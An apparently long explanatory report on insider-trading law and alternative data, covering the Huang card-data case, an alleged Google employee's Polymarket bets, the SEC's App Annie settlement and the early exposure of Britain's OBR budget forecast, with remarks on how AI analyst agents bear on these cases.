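The trader can judge how far to trust the estimate by how much the share has varied in the past. If it has stayed between 2.38 and 2.42 percent, the forecast lies between $1,041 million and $1,059 million, well above the consensus. If it has varied between 2.2 and 2.6 percent, the forecast ranges from $969 million to $1,145 million, and the trader cannot tell whether the company will beat the consensus.

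### Why 2.4 percent was enough

At trial the SEC relied mainly on Stephen Graham, one of its financial analysts. He found that the Capital One data covered an average of only 2.4 percent of the companies' sales, but that for 132 of the 226 companies it had a statistically significant relationship to total revenue. When the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Nan Huang*, he wrote that all the correlations were above 0.5 and 132 were above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of figures move together perfectly (Kearney, 2016). At a correlation of 0.75, the card data would account for about 56 percent (0.75 squared) of the variation in revenue in a simple straight-line model.

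Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Many shops are busiest in December, so their card sales and total revenue would rise and fall together even if analysts learned nothing new from the card data. Graham's other test was more relevant, because a trader profits from what the data adds to the forecasts that other investors already have. He ran a regression with analysts' reports and card data as separate variables to see how each related to revenue, and concluded that it further supported the card data's predictive power.

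Huang's expert answered that correlation alone cannot show that one set of figures predicts or causes another. He also believed his own tests showed that the card data could not accurately predict changes in the retailers' share prices, but he did not dispute that the data correlated with their revenues. This seriously weakened his argument, because share prices depend on much besides revenue, and Kearney held that the SEC did not have to prove any effect on the price. The jury had to decide whether a reasonable investor would have considered the data significant.

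Huang also argued that the sample was too small. He cited a case in which the Third Circuit had dismissed as immaterial an item worth 0.54 percent of Westinghouse's net income. The Third Circuit agreed that information about a very small percentage of revenue might not be material. But in *Westinghouse* 0.54 percent was the size of the item itself, while Huang's 2.4 percent was a sample from which he could estimate the other 97.6 percent. Kearney also pointed to a case about the golf club maker Adams Golf, in which the Third Circuit had refused to treat a fact as immaterial merely because it concerned about 2 percent of the clubs sold that quarter.

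Huang also objected that the SEC had not examined everything investors knew on the day of each trade. Graham conceded this but said the analysts' reports "include pretty much everything." Kearney refused to make the SEC put every available fact about each company into evidence.

Both courts also treated Huang's own behaviour as evidence. He searched for the data before each trade, and Graham calculated that he made about $1.48 million over three years, a return of 12,929 percent, which implies he started with only about $11,000. The repeated searches are more telling than the return, because they show that Huang evidently thought the secret data was worth checking, while a large return on a small stake could also come from luck.

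The Third Circuit upheld the verdict in April 2017, but its decision is a limited guide to other cases. It is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later judges, and the court considered only whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict. Huang had stayed in China and invoked his right against self-incrimination, and Kearney had told the jurors they could draw an adverse inference about materiality. The verdict form also had only one question, whether Huang had engaged in insider trading, so nobody knows which companies' data the jurors found material.

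That mattered when the court worked out what he owed. The SEC obtained an order for about $13.5 million: $4,403,545 in disgorgement (the repayment of illegal profits), $288,965 in interest, and a penalty of $8,807,090, twice the disgorgement. The disgorgement figure counted only Huang's winning trades, so it was about three times Graham's estimate of his net profit. The Third Circuit said net profit was normally the right measure, but Huang had refused to offer an alternative figure. Only about $300,000 of the winnings came from the companies for which Graham had found no significant correlation.

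### The same calculation with permission

Suppose a fund buys the $25.2 million figure from a data vendor that sells anonymous totals from a panel of cardholders. The fund divides the figure by 2.4 percent, gets $1,050 million and buys the shares. Its forecast is as important as Huang's, and hardly anyone else has seen it. But if the bank has licensed its records for investment research, it knows that buyers will trade on them, so the fund has not deceived the bank under *O'Hagan*. The fund also owes no duty to the retailer's shareholders.

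The licence protects the fund only if the permission is valid at every step from the data's source to the fund. The vendor must have the right to sell the records, its contract with the fund must allow trading, and the panel must not contain figures that a retailer supplied in confidence. Vendors commonly promise that they meet these conditions, but those promises can be false.

By the same reasoning, Capital One could probably have traded on its own totals without committing this kind of fraud, because it was the source of the information. Its agreements with customers and merchants might still have forbidden such trades.

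An AI analyst agent has to know which account it used to get a figure, who granted the access and for what purpose, because the figure itself doesn't show any of this. A bank that lets an internal agent read card records to detect fraud has not agreed to let anyone use them to pick shares. Yet if someone asked that agent to forecast a retailer's sales from everything it could find, it might repeat Huang's thousands of searches in minutes.

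### Google's search rankings

Google publishes "Year in Search", a list of the year's top trending searches, every December. In October 2025 the prediction market Polymarket began offering contracts on who would appear in it. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a "no" share does the reverse. If yes shares cost 5 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 5 percent.

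On 27 May 2026 the authorities made public a criminal complaint against Spagnuolo, who lived in Switzerland. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he read the unpublished results in an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. He then allegedly risked $2,754,092 through the Polymarket account "AlphaRaccoon" and made about $1.2 million in profit.

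Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* sets out the alleged timeline. Spagnuolo opened the data around 15 October and began betting the next day. Knauth, who reported the charges for Reuters, writes that the rapper Kendrick Lamar was then first in the internal figures and that Spagnuolo bet on him. On 27 November Spagnuolo allegedly looked again, saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar, and bet on d4vd about three hours later. Google published the list on 4 December with d4vd at the top.

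Most of the money allegedly went on bets that were already likely to win. IBTimes UK's *Google Employee Allegedly Made $1.2M Betting on D4vd as 2025's Top-Searched Name* reports stakes of $937,688 against Bianca Censori coming first and $613,587 against Pope Leo XIV. Inside knowledge is valuable for such bets as well, because it makes a probable gain nearly certain, so the bettor can safely stake far more.

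If the allegations are true, Spagnuolo needed much less skill than Huang. Huang had a sample and had to estimate the total, whereas Spagnuolo could read the current ranking and only had to judge whether it would change before December.

Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) points out that the case concerns neither earnings nor mergers, the usual subjects of insider trading. A list of popular searches would hardly move Google's share price, but it fully determined how these contracts paid out. Any internal fact can become price-sensitive once someone opens a market on it. An agent that screened only for financial secrets would not have flagged the search rankings.

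### What an outsider could have predicted

People outside Google could legitimately try to make the same forecast. Google Trends, a free public tool, shows how interest in a search term changes over time on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent could compare the leading names there, add news coverage and estimate who would come first. It would lack the exact method Google uses to compile the final list. Using public data this way would not deceive Google, so the misappropriation theory would not stop the agent's owner from betting on the result, even if other traders thought the forecast improbable.

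The complaint describes the market's estimate of d4vd's chances as "near-zero probability". That estimate reasonably measures what outsiders expected, but not the best forecast they could have made. News stories linking the singer to a killing were public, and an outsider with a good model might have detected the searches that followed. A correct bet at long odds therefore does not prove that someone saw the answer, just as an accurate earnings forecast did not prove a leak in *Newman*.

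The authorities also stress that the account was almost always right, across at least 23 contracts. How much this proves depends on how hard the bets were. If each had a 97 percent chance of winning, an honest gambler would win all 23 about half the time. If each had a 70 percent chance, he would do so about once in 3,600 attempts. (Both figures treat the bets as independent, which they were not, since only one person can come first.)

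The payouts suggest that the harder case is closer to the truth. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts*, the account received about $3.9 million when the contracts paid out. It had therefore paid about 70 cents for each dollar it received.

The alleged order of events is stronger evidence than the success rate. An outsider might have switched from Lamar to d4vd in late November, but would have had no reason to time the switch for three hours after an employee opened Google's internal figures. Debevoise notes that the complaint relies heavily on this sequence. An agent's logs could provide the same kind of evidence. They could also clear its owner if they showed that the agent based its forecast on public pages and never opened the internal tool.

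ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the employee used "a tool available to all employees" to see marketing material, but betting on such information was a serious breach of policy. Information that every employee can read may still not be public, and being allowed to read it doesn't mean being allowed to bet on it. But the tool's availability to all employees seems to weaken the prosecutors' claim that Google closely guarded a commercially valuable secret.

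### Rule 180.1 and the open legal questions

Since Polymarket's contracts are not company shares, the authorities used commodities law. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove explains that Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act bans "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with swaps or sales of commodities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, applies that ban through its Rule 180.1.

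The rule closely follows the SEC's Rule 10b-5, and it covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. It does not create a general duty to share information with the other side of a trade, so a grain company can trade on what it privately knows about its own harvest. But a trader can break the rule by misappropriating someone else's information. The CFTC alleges in a parallel civil suit that Spagnuolo owed Google a duty of confidentiality and breached it by trading.

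Rule 180.1 covers this case only if the contracts are swaps or otherwise fall under the Act. The Act's definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) suggests that the government may find such a consequence harder to show for Spagnuolo than for Gannon Van Dyke. Van Dyke, a US soldier who took part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, is accused of using classified information to bet on it beforehand. Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices, while a list of popular searches seems mostly to affect Google.

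Prosecutors have also charged Spagnuolo with wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property but not a swap. The Second Circuit made that harder to prove in *United States v. Chastain* (2025), when it vacated the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on advance knowledge of which items its homepage would feature. As Sidley describes the ruling, confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud statute only if it has economic value to the business. This is why prosecutors emphasize in the complaint the advertising revenue that Google earns from a well-timed release.

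Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the criminal charges on 2 September 2026. According to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), he does not outright deny making money from Google's internal information. His lawyers argue that the bets were not swaps, and that treating them as swaps would turn even a charity raffle into a financial instrument. They also say the data had no commercial value to Google, and that US law does not reach a foreigner in Zurich using a platform run by a Panama-based entity and closed to Americans. The third charge, money laundering, concerns his alleged efforts to hide the proceeds of the wire fraud. He is free on a $2.2 million bond, and the motion still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026.

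Other cases may settle whether event contracts are swaps before Spagnuolo's does. In October prosecutors argued that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic" and therefore qualify as swaps, despite what two appeals courts had said about event contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). In November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on another platform, Novig, are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Van Dyke is due to stand trial in New York, and the judge in his case has left the swap question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). If the courts decide that Spagnuolo's contracts were not swaps, the commodities fraud charge and the CFTC's suit would probably fail, and the wire fraud charge would depend on how much a list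 of popular searches was worth to Google before the company published it.

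## App Annie and estimates built on confidential data

App Annie, a San Francisco company that sold figures on mobile app performance, assured trading firms that they could lawfully trade on its data. From late 2014 to mid-2018, it broke the promises that assurance relied on. In September 2021, the company and its co-founder, Bertrand Schmitt, settled the SEC's first case against a seller of alternative data. *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021) sets out the SEC's findings, which the company and Schmitt neither admitted nor denied.

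### A free product and a paid one

App Annie offered companies a free product, Connect, for tracking their own apps' downloads, revenue and usage. In return, the companies gave App Annie their app store login details, which it used to collect their confidential figures. App Annie earned nearly all its revenue from Intelligence, a subscription to estimates of how apps were performing. More than 100 trading firms subscribed, and Schmitt had the company charge them more than other customers.

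Few app makers would want a rival or a hedge fund to see their exact sales, so App Annie's terms of service said it would use their data to produce estimates only "from aggregated pools of information", so that nobody could identify one company's figures. A statistical model can meet that condition. For example, App Annie could use data from thousands of apps to calculate how many downloads usually put an app tenth in the public store rankings, then apply that average to whichever app is tenth today.

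App Annie told trading firms that it used such a model, that it regularly reviewed its compliance with the law on material nonpublic information (MNPI), and that it kept public companies' Connect data out of the model. But it held no regular reviews. Schmitt had agreed to exclude some public companies' data, but the company didn't write the policy down until April 2017. The written version excluded only app revenue, and only for companies that earned more than 5 percent of their total revenue from apps.

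The 5 percent cut-off had some logic. If an app brings in 4 percent of a company's revenue, a 10 percent surprise in the app's sales changes total revenue by only 0.4 percent. But investors in a young social network may care more about downloads than sales, and the policy did not restrict download or usage data. App Annie also failed to make sure its staff followed the policy.

### Moving the estimates towards the answer

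Subscribers complained that the estimates were inaccurate. By 2014, a group of engineers in Beijing, the "Delivery Team", was looking up the actual figures and changing the estimates by hand to bring them closer to those figures. The engineers concentrated on the apps that most interested the highest-paying subscribers. They had no statistical basis for the changes and kept no record of them. Some colleagues heard only that there was a "QA" (quality assurance) process.

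The complaints continued, and some subscribers moved to competitors. In mid-2016 the chief data scientist proposed overhauling the model, but Schmitt rejected the idea as too slow and expensive. That October Schmitt approved a cheaper step called "error-halving". Software compared the model's estimate for each Connect user's app with the actual figure and halved the gap if it exceeded a set percentage. The chief data scientist refused to help because he thought greater accuracy should come from a better model. The Delivery Team phased in the change between March and June 2017 so that subscribers would not notice.

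If *E* is the model's estimate and *A* is the actual figure, App Annie delivered (*E* + *A*) ÷ 2 whenever the gap was too large. The SEC did not publish the threshold, so suppose it was 20 percent. If an app has 1 million downloads and the model estimates 1.4 million, the subscriber receives:

(1.4 million + 1.0 million) ÷ 2 = 1.2 million

The 1.2 million figure looks like any other estimate, and it is still 20 percent too high. But anyone who also had the model's original estimate of 1.4 million could recover the confidential figure exactly, since 2 × 1.2 million − 1.4 million = 1.0 million.

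Error-halving can make a poor model look respectable. App Annie advertised that 80 to 90 percent of its estimates for top-ranked apps fell within 20 percent of the actual figures. With a 20 percent threshold, halving brings every estimate that was up to 40 percent wrong inside that range. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that gets only 53 percent of its estimates within 20 percent would appear to get 85 percent. (How much of App Annie's advertised accuracy came from the alterations is unknown.)

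### Fraud without insider trading

The SEC accused App Annie and Schmitt of deceiving subscribers about how the company produced its estimates and what controls it had, not of insider trading. App Annie did not trade shares itself, and Rule 10b-5 covers such deception only if it is connected with the purchase or sale of a security. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Davis Polk Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Against Alternative Data Provider* explains that the SEC found this connection because App Annie encouraged subscribing firms to trade on the estimates, and they did. The company said in its sales materials that the data could "sharpen earnings forecasts", and its staff suggested ways to trade ahead of earnings announcements.

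SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the settlement stretched the required connection too far, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie*. Her objection has some force, because a company that lies about how it makes a product normally cheats its customers, not the stock market. But App Annie's lies concerned whether its customers could lawfully trade on the product, and the SEC found that they would not have used it without those assurances. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Alt Data Firms Face Heat From SEC, Clients After App Annie Case* (2021) called the SEC's theory "novel and bold". App Annie settled, so no court tested the theory in this case.

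The theory also made the SEC's task easier because the agency did not have to prove that any particular estimate, which still contained model errors, was material nonpublic information when a firm traded on it.

The SEC charged no subscriber. Its order does not explain why, but it describes the trading firms as "unknowing". A tippee is liable under *Dirks* only if it knew or should have known of a breach, and these firms had heard repeatedly that there was none. Patterson Belknap warns that an investor who knowingly bought data that the provider had no right to share would itself risk a fraud case. A firm that noticed warning signs and kept buying could also be at risk, since *Obus* lets the SEC argue in a civil suit that a trader had reason to know of the breach.

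### The settlement and the response

App Annie agreed to pay $10 million and Schmitt $300,000. Schmitt also agreed not to serve as an officer or director of a public company for three years. App Annie had already changed its practices in June 2018, after it learned of the investigation. It stopped altering estimates and excluded all public companies' data from the model, and its board replaced Schmitt as chief executive. The company eventually adopted the new model that he had turned down.

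Schmitt wrote on LinkedIn that he deeply regretted the procedures that had led to the case. The Verge's *App Annie will pay $10 million to settle a fraud investigation* also quotes him insisting that the company had not disclosed confidential customer information or MNPI to outsiders, and that the SEC "has made no such claim". The order does not accuse App Annie of giving subscribers the raw figures, but it does find that the company sold them estimates refined with confidential data. An estimate that has been moved halfway to a secret number reveals something about that number, even if the reader cannot work it out exactly.

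According to The Business of Business, the company said it had revised its procedures "to ensure the exclusion of all confidential public company data" from its estimates. In PocketGamer.biz's *App Annie to pay $10 million following SEC securities fraud charge*, Theodore Krantz, Schmitt's successor, warns that many businesses may be unknowingly relying on confidential public-company information, and says that the whole alternative data industry "needs to be regulated". Krantz had a commercial reason to call for regulation, since it would also have bound App Annie's competitors, but his warning is plausible.

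### What buyers were told to do

Attorneys at Schulte Roth & Zabel soon warned funds in Bloomberg Law that a vendor's promises in a data licence are not enough. They said funds commonly check the "chain of consent" by asking the vendor to show the permission it received from every source in the chain. They wrote that a fund should do this check before accepting even a sample of risky data, reject any vendor that fails it, and repeat it from time to time.

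In a memo published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Davis Polk advised companies that supply data to vendors to state in their contracts whether anyone may use the data for trading. An explicit term would also help an AI analyst agent, because it is much easier to apply than a general promise of confidentiality.

On 26 April 2022 the SEC published *Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance Issues* (2022), a risk alert in which its examinations staff describe faults they have found at the firms they inspect. It concerned investment advisers' legal duty to keep policies against the misuse of MNPI. Its short passage on alternative data, quoted in Akin Gump's *SEC Division of Examinations (Finally) Speaks on Alternative Data* (2022), criticises advisers for "ad hoc and inconsistent diligence". Some checked only some of their vendors. Others checked each new vendor but had no system for deciding when to check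 again, for instance after the vendor changed how it collected data. Some could not produce documents showing they had followed their own policies. Debevoise's *The SEC’s New Risk Alert Warns about the Use of Alternative Data* (2022) adds that some had no procedure for assessing the terms and legal obligations attached to the data.

The point about repeating checks applies to App Annie, since a fund that approved the company in 2015 and never checked again would have missed the introduction of error-halving in 2017. But the alert mostly covers a fund's procedures and gives little guidance on which data the fund may use. It states that alternative data "does not necessarily contain MNPI", and Akin Gump infers from this that the SEC thinks some of it might.

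Use of improper data can also be hard to undo when it is discovered late. A partner at Debevoise told Bloomberg Law that a regulator might order a fund to remove such data from its trading algorithms. If an agent had copied a vendor's estimates into months of notes and memos, its operator would similarly need to know which conclusions depended on those estimates.

### The enforcement record since 2021

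App Annie appears to be the SEC's only case of its kind, with no later action against a seller or user of alternative data apparent up to early December 2026. A minor action could have gone unnoticed because, according to Mondaq, the agency has largely replaced explanatory press releases with bare litigation releases.

The SEC's priorities have also changed. JD Supra's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Developments from the SEC, CFTC, and PCAOB* describes how the agency, under new leadership, has returned to conventional fraud and insider trading and moved away from "more novel or technical violations". Two cases from 2026 fit that description. In April the SEC (2026) filed a settled case accusing Rakesh Ahuja, a former employee of an investment advisory firm, of trading on confidential information from his job. InvestmentNews' *Court bars EDGAR filing agent employee after insider trading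 guilty plea* (2026) reports that in November a court barred an employee of a filing agent, which submits companies' documents to the SEC, from further violations after he admitted trading on filings before they were published. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) expected enforcement to speed up in the second half of the year, but that doesn't necessarily mean more cases about data vendors.

In the closest later case, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the antivirus company Avast in 2024 to pay $16.5 million for selling users' browsing records without proper notice or consent through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. The Record reports that Jumpshot's customers included investment companies, and that Avast had relied on a faulty algorithm to remove identifying details. As with App Annie, buyers received data that the seller had not anonymised as promised.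 This time the injured parties were the people whose records were sold, and the case did not depend on whether anyone had traded.

With so few cases, buyers have little guidance. Shearman and Sterling (2022) noted that regulators had acted where there was a clear violation, but that there was "less clarity around other data types". The Schulte Roth lawyers pointed out that the App Annie order did not address data scraped from websites, which is probably what an AI analyst agent uses most.

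Funds are buying more data. In Lowenstein Sandler's *AI’s Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026), a survey of 107 people at private fund managers, 90 percent said their firms used alternative data, up from 67 percent a year earlier. In the same survey, 80 percent said their firms had a formal written policy on it, but App Annie also had a written policy during the last year of its fraud. Demand could grow further if the SEC lets companies opt out of quarterly reporting, a possibility examined in *Will SEC reporting proposal supercharge alt data providers?* (Raman Jones and Jheeta, 2026). Investors would then go longer without official figures to check a vendor's estimates against.

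### Could a subscriber have noticed?

Suppose the agent forecasting an exercise bike maker's sales buys an estimate of the company's app downloads, and the vendor's figure is 1.2 million. The agent can compare the figure with other evidence, but it can't tell from the number alone whether a model produced it or an engineer looked up the actual count in confidential data. The agent could still look for signs of trouble in the vendor's figures over time.

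A check for implausibly accurate forecasts, the obvious test, would not have caught App Annie. While the company was altering its estimates with confidential data, subscribers were complaining that they were too *inaccurate*, and even its advertisements claimed only to be within 20 percent most of the time. Such a check misses a vendor that cheats to rescue a bad model. It would also flag a vendor with an excellent lawful model, because high accuracy is weak evidence of wrongdoing, as the analyst's nearly perfect Dell forecast showed in *Newman*.

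Unexplained corrections are a better sign that a vendor is using confidential data. Suppose an app earns $100 million in each of two quarters, and App Annie's model overestimates by 18 percent in the first and 22 percent in the second. If App Annie halved only errors above 20 percent, it would deliver estimates of $118 million and then $111 million. A trader would see sales fall by 6 percent when they had not changed. An agent that also followed the app's public store ranking might notice that the ranking had not moved. But honest vendors also change their models, and App Annie phased in the halving over several months to make it hard to notice.

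Complaints prompted the manual changes, so they left a different pattern. If a fund complained about one app and only that app's estimate improved, the fund had grounds to ask what the vendor had done. The vendor might have an innocent explanation, such as having confused two apps with similar names. A fund should not complain just to see what happens, because the complaint might prompt the vendor to look up the confidential figure.

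Subscribers could seldom check whether App Annie had really excluded public companies' data by comparing its estimates for public and private companies' apps. If it had, its estimates for public companies' apps should probably have been somewhat worse than those for similar apps owned by private companies, and equal accuracy would be suspicious. But the test requires the true figures for both groups, and private companies rarely publish theirs. Even for public companies, a subscriber would need about 100 comparisons to distinguish a vendor whose estimates are within 20 percent of the true figure 90 percent of the time from one whose estimates are that close 80 percent of the time. Comparing apps that used Connect with apps that did not would be more informative, because error-halving applied only to Connect users, but subscribers generally lacked the data to do this, although App Annie had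 it.

The strongest warning was in App Annie's advertising. The company said its estimates were the most accurate in the industry because it had confidential figures from more than a million connected apps. An agent could have concluded from that claim and the terms of service that App Annie held the actual results of companies whose performance it was estimating, and that only its own restraint kept those results out of the product. This doesn't prove misuse, but it is a good reason to refer the source to a compliance officer before using the data.

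The officer would have needed more than a questionnaire. Trading firms sent App Annie questions about its controls and received false answers, and the sales staff who dealt with them did not know about the alterations. Asking for the written policy would have worked better, because App Annie had none before April 2017, and the later document would have contradicted the company's claim that it excluded public companies' data.

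Even that would not have revealed the alterations. To find them, an independent auditor could have picked some estimates that App Annie had already delivered and had the company rerun its model on the stored inputs. Wherever the Delivery Team or error-halving had changed an estimate, the rerun would have given a different number. The vendor has to cooperate and keep its old inputs and model versions for this test to work, but the auditor doesn't need to know the true figures and the subscriber doesn't need to see the model. According to the SEC (2021), examinations by its staff, who can demand a firm's internal records, contributed to the case. A fund cannot demand a vendor's records, but it can make the test a condition of buying the data.

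## The British budget forecast and other documents found by guessing web addresses

An AI analyst agent can find an unpublished figure without a tipster or a data vendor, because organisations sometimes leave confidential files on the open web by mistake. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that forecasts the government's finances, did this on 26 November 2025. About an hour before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented her Budget, anyone who typed the right web address could read the OBR's Budget forecast. It contained two figures that investors in government bonds wanted to know: tax rises would be worth £26.1 billion by 2029–30, and Reeves would have about £22 billion to spare under her borrowing rules.

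### How the file became reachable

The address was easy to guess. The OBR's previous forecast had a file name ending in "March_2025", and only the month changed in the new one. According to the BBC (2025), OBR staff knew that outsiders could work out the address but thought the website's software would keep them out until publication.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later worked out why the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) website had not kept the forecast private. The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* explains that the website used an add-on called Download Monitor, which normally controls access to files and can withhold them until a set time. But someone had turned on its "Redirect to file" option, which lets people read PDFs in their browsers by sending them to the file's true location. The add-on's documentation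 warned that visitors could then bypass Download Monitor. To make the option work, someone also had to make the folder public. When the web developer uploaded the forecast to what everyone involved took to be a private draft area, anyone who had or guessed its address could open it.

### Hundreds of failed attempts, then thousands of downloads

Two of the OBR's non-executive directors oversaw a quick inquiry, which the OBR published on 1 December as *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025). They did not have the full logs, because these belonged to a contractor of the website's hosting company. The NCSC obtained the logs and published much larger figures in February 2026.

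| | First inquiry | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| First failed request for the file | 05:16 on 26 November | 15:22 on 25 November |
| Failed requests before the upload | 44, from seven internet addresses | 534, from ten internet addresses |
| First successful download | 11:35 | 11:35:17 |
| Successful downloads | 43 | at least 24,701 |
| Early accesses to the March 2025 forecast | 1 | 16 |

Of the 534 failed requests, 520 carried the same unusual "User Agent", the text a browser or other program sends to identify itself. These requests usually came 60 to 90 seconds apart, from four internet addresses belonging to one service provider. (The NCSC's summary mentions only one address, but its timeline gives four.) They ran from 16:24 until 23:57 on the 25th, for nine minutes early the next morning, and again from about 09:10 until the file appeared. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that a program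 made them. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) adds, as a working hypothesis, that one person or organisation was behind all 520, but neither review identified who it was.

The first successful download went to one of those four addresses, within minutes of the upload. Reuters sent out its first alert at 11:41. By then the logs had recorded only 13 successful downloads, two of which were previews that Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp generate automatically when someone shares a link. So for almost six minutes, at most a dozen or so people had direct access to a document that could move the bond market. A person would struggle to find the important numbers in its 203 pages that quickly, but an agent could do it in seconds.

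The BBC's journalists guessed the address after seeing the Reuters alerts, and other people shared the link on social media. The web developer renamed the file at 12:07, but copies stored on servers around the world remained available, and people made another 1,869 full downloads that afternoon. HM Treasury states that people downloaded the forecast "in full" at least 24,701 times. This appears to be a mistake, since the NCSC's breakdown adds up to about 22,400 full downloads, and most of the rest were partial. The NCSC roughly estimates that at least 14,110 people got the file before Reeves finished speaking.

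The same weakness had exposed the March 2025 forecast. The first inquiry found one early access, five minutes into the Chancellor's speech, and some signs that it came from inside the public sector. The NCSC found 16 early accesses within about eleven minutes, all through one service provider, and no evidence of a public-sector link. Reuters has since said that it obtained the March forecast early, and HM Treasury reproduces alerts that Reuters sent from 12:44, while the Chancellor was still speaking. HM Treasury found no sign that anyone at the OBR, the Treasury or another news organisation noticed the alerts. The logs go back only 12 months, so nobody can say whether outsiders read earlier forecasts in the same way.

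Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR, resigned on 1 December. Two days later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices British markets, told Parliament that it had not begun an enforcement investigation. In July 2026, the FCA's chief executive wrote that it had "found no basis for further action with regards to market abuse", in a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from FCA on information handling, dated 6 July 2026* (2026). The letter doesn't establish that nobody traded early, and the NCSC had examined web logs, not trades.

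The FCA also revised its advice to public bodies. *Inside information* gives the OBR's forecast as a possible example of inside information, and recommends that bodies leave such information up if they publish it by accident. The OBR tried to take its forecast down, but the FCA's advice is sensible because once some traders have a copy, removing the file mainly keeps it from everyone else.

### Lying to get in and finding a way in

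Suppose a US-listed exercise bike maker made the same mistake with its quarterly results, and a fund's agent fetched them at 11:35. The results would be material, and probably also nonpublic, because a file that a dozen strangers have found is hardly "broadly disseminated". But under *Chiarella*, trading on material nonpublic information is not illegal by itself. The fund has promised the company nothing and no insider has tipped it off, so the SEC would have to show that the agent deceived someone by fetching the file.

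The leading case on this point is the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). In October 2007 a hacker tried several times to get IMS Health's earnings from the secure server of the firm that hosted its investor pages, and succeeded at 2:15 p.m., minutes after the earnings reached the server. At 2:52 Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian who had never traded in his new brokerage account, began buying about $42,000 worth of options that would pay out if IMS shares fell. The shares fell 28 percent the next morning, and he made about $286,000.

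The trial judge refused to freeze the money. She thought Dorozhko had probably stolen the earnings information, but ruled that a device is "deceptive" only if it involves a breach of fiduciary duty, and he owed no such duty to anyone. The appeals court disagreed and held that an outright lie can be deceptive even if the person telling it owes no fiduciary duty.

According to SEC Actions' *Pushing the Edges of Insider Trading*, the SEC had argued that every hacker lies, either by posing as another user or by exploiting a weakness in the code. The Second Circuit accepted the argument for hackers who pose as someone else. It was unsure about those who exploit a weakness, which might be "mere theft", and sent the case back for the judge to find out how the hacker had got in. Dorozhko then stopped defending himself and the SEC won unopposed, so the case never produced a ruling on whether exploiting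 a weakness counts as lying.

Guessing an address looks even less deceptive than exploiting faulty code. The person guessing does not claim to be an employee or a customer, and the OBR's server would have sent the file to anyone. A prosecutor might point out that this person knows the file is not meant for him, but taking advantage of someone's mistake is different from causing it with a lie.

A program can put any text in its User Agent, so it can misidentify itself to a website. In 2010 an associate of Andrew Auernheimer wrote a program that guessed AT&T web addresses containing iPad serial numbers, presented itself as an iPad, and collected about 114,000 customers' email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Third Circuit threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong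 state. The court said in a footnote that they had shown no evidence that the program broke through a password or any other code barrier. It did not decide whether guessing addresses was a crime, and the case did not involve securities fraud. If a website admits everyone, a false User Agent gains the visitor nothing. But if the site blocks automated visitors and an agent gets in by posing as a person using an ordinary browser, the SEC could argue that this is a lie about identity of the kind in *Dorozhko*.

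### A crawler at Business Wire and another at Twitter

The SEC had already brought a case about a crawler, a program that fetches one web page after another. In November 2005 the SEC (2005) accused Lohmus Haavel & Viisemann, an Estonian financial firm, and two of its staff of stealing more than 360 unreleased announcements by more than 200 US companies from the website of Business Wire, which distributes companies' news. According to Investment Executive's *Estonian bank illegally traded in advance of news releases, SEC alleges*, the SEC claimed that the firm had become a Business Wire client in June 2004 solely to get into the clients' part of the site. Its crawler allegedly gathered details there of other clients' upcoming announcements, including when they were due.

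Business Wire's chairman, Lorry Lokey, disputed part of this account, insisting in ISN's *SEC halts traders' $7.8M hacking scheme* that nobody had reached the file of news releases before distribution. The SEC's *Lohmus Haavel & Viisemann, et al* (2007) records that the firm and one of its employees, Oliver Peek, agreed to a final judgment in May 2007, so no court had to decide exactly what the crawler had reached or whether its use had deceived anyone.

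On the SEC's version of events, though, the case for deception is fairly strong. The firm got access to Business Wire by pretending to be an ordinary customer with news to distribute, although it used its own login and did not impersonate anyone. A visitor who guessed the address of the OBR's forecast had not misled anyone in this way.

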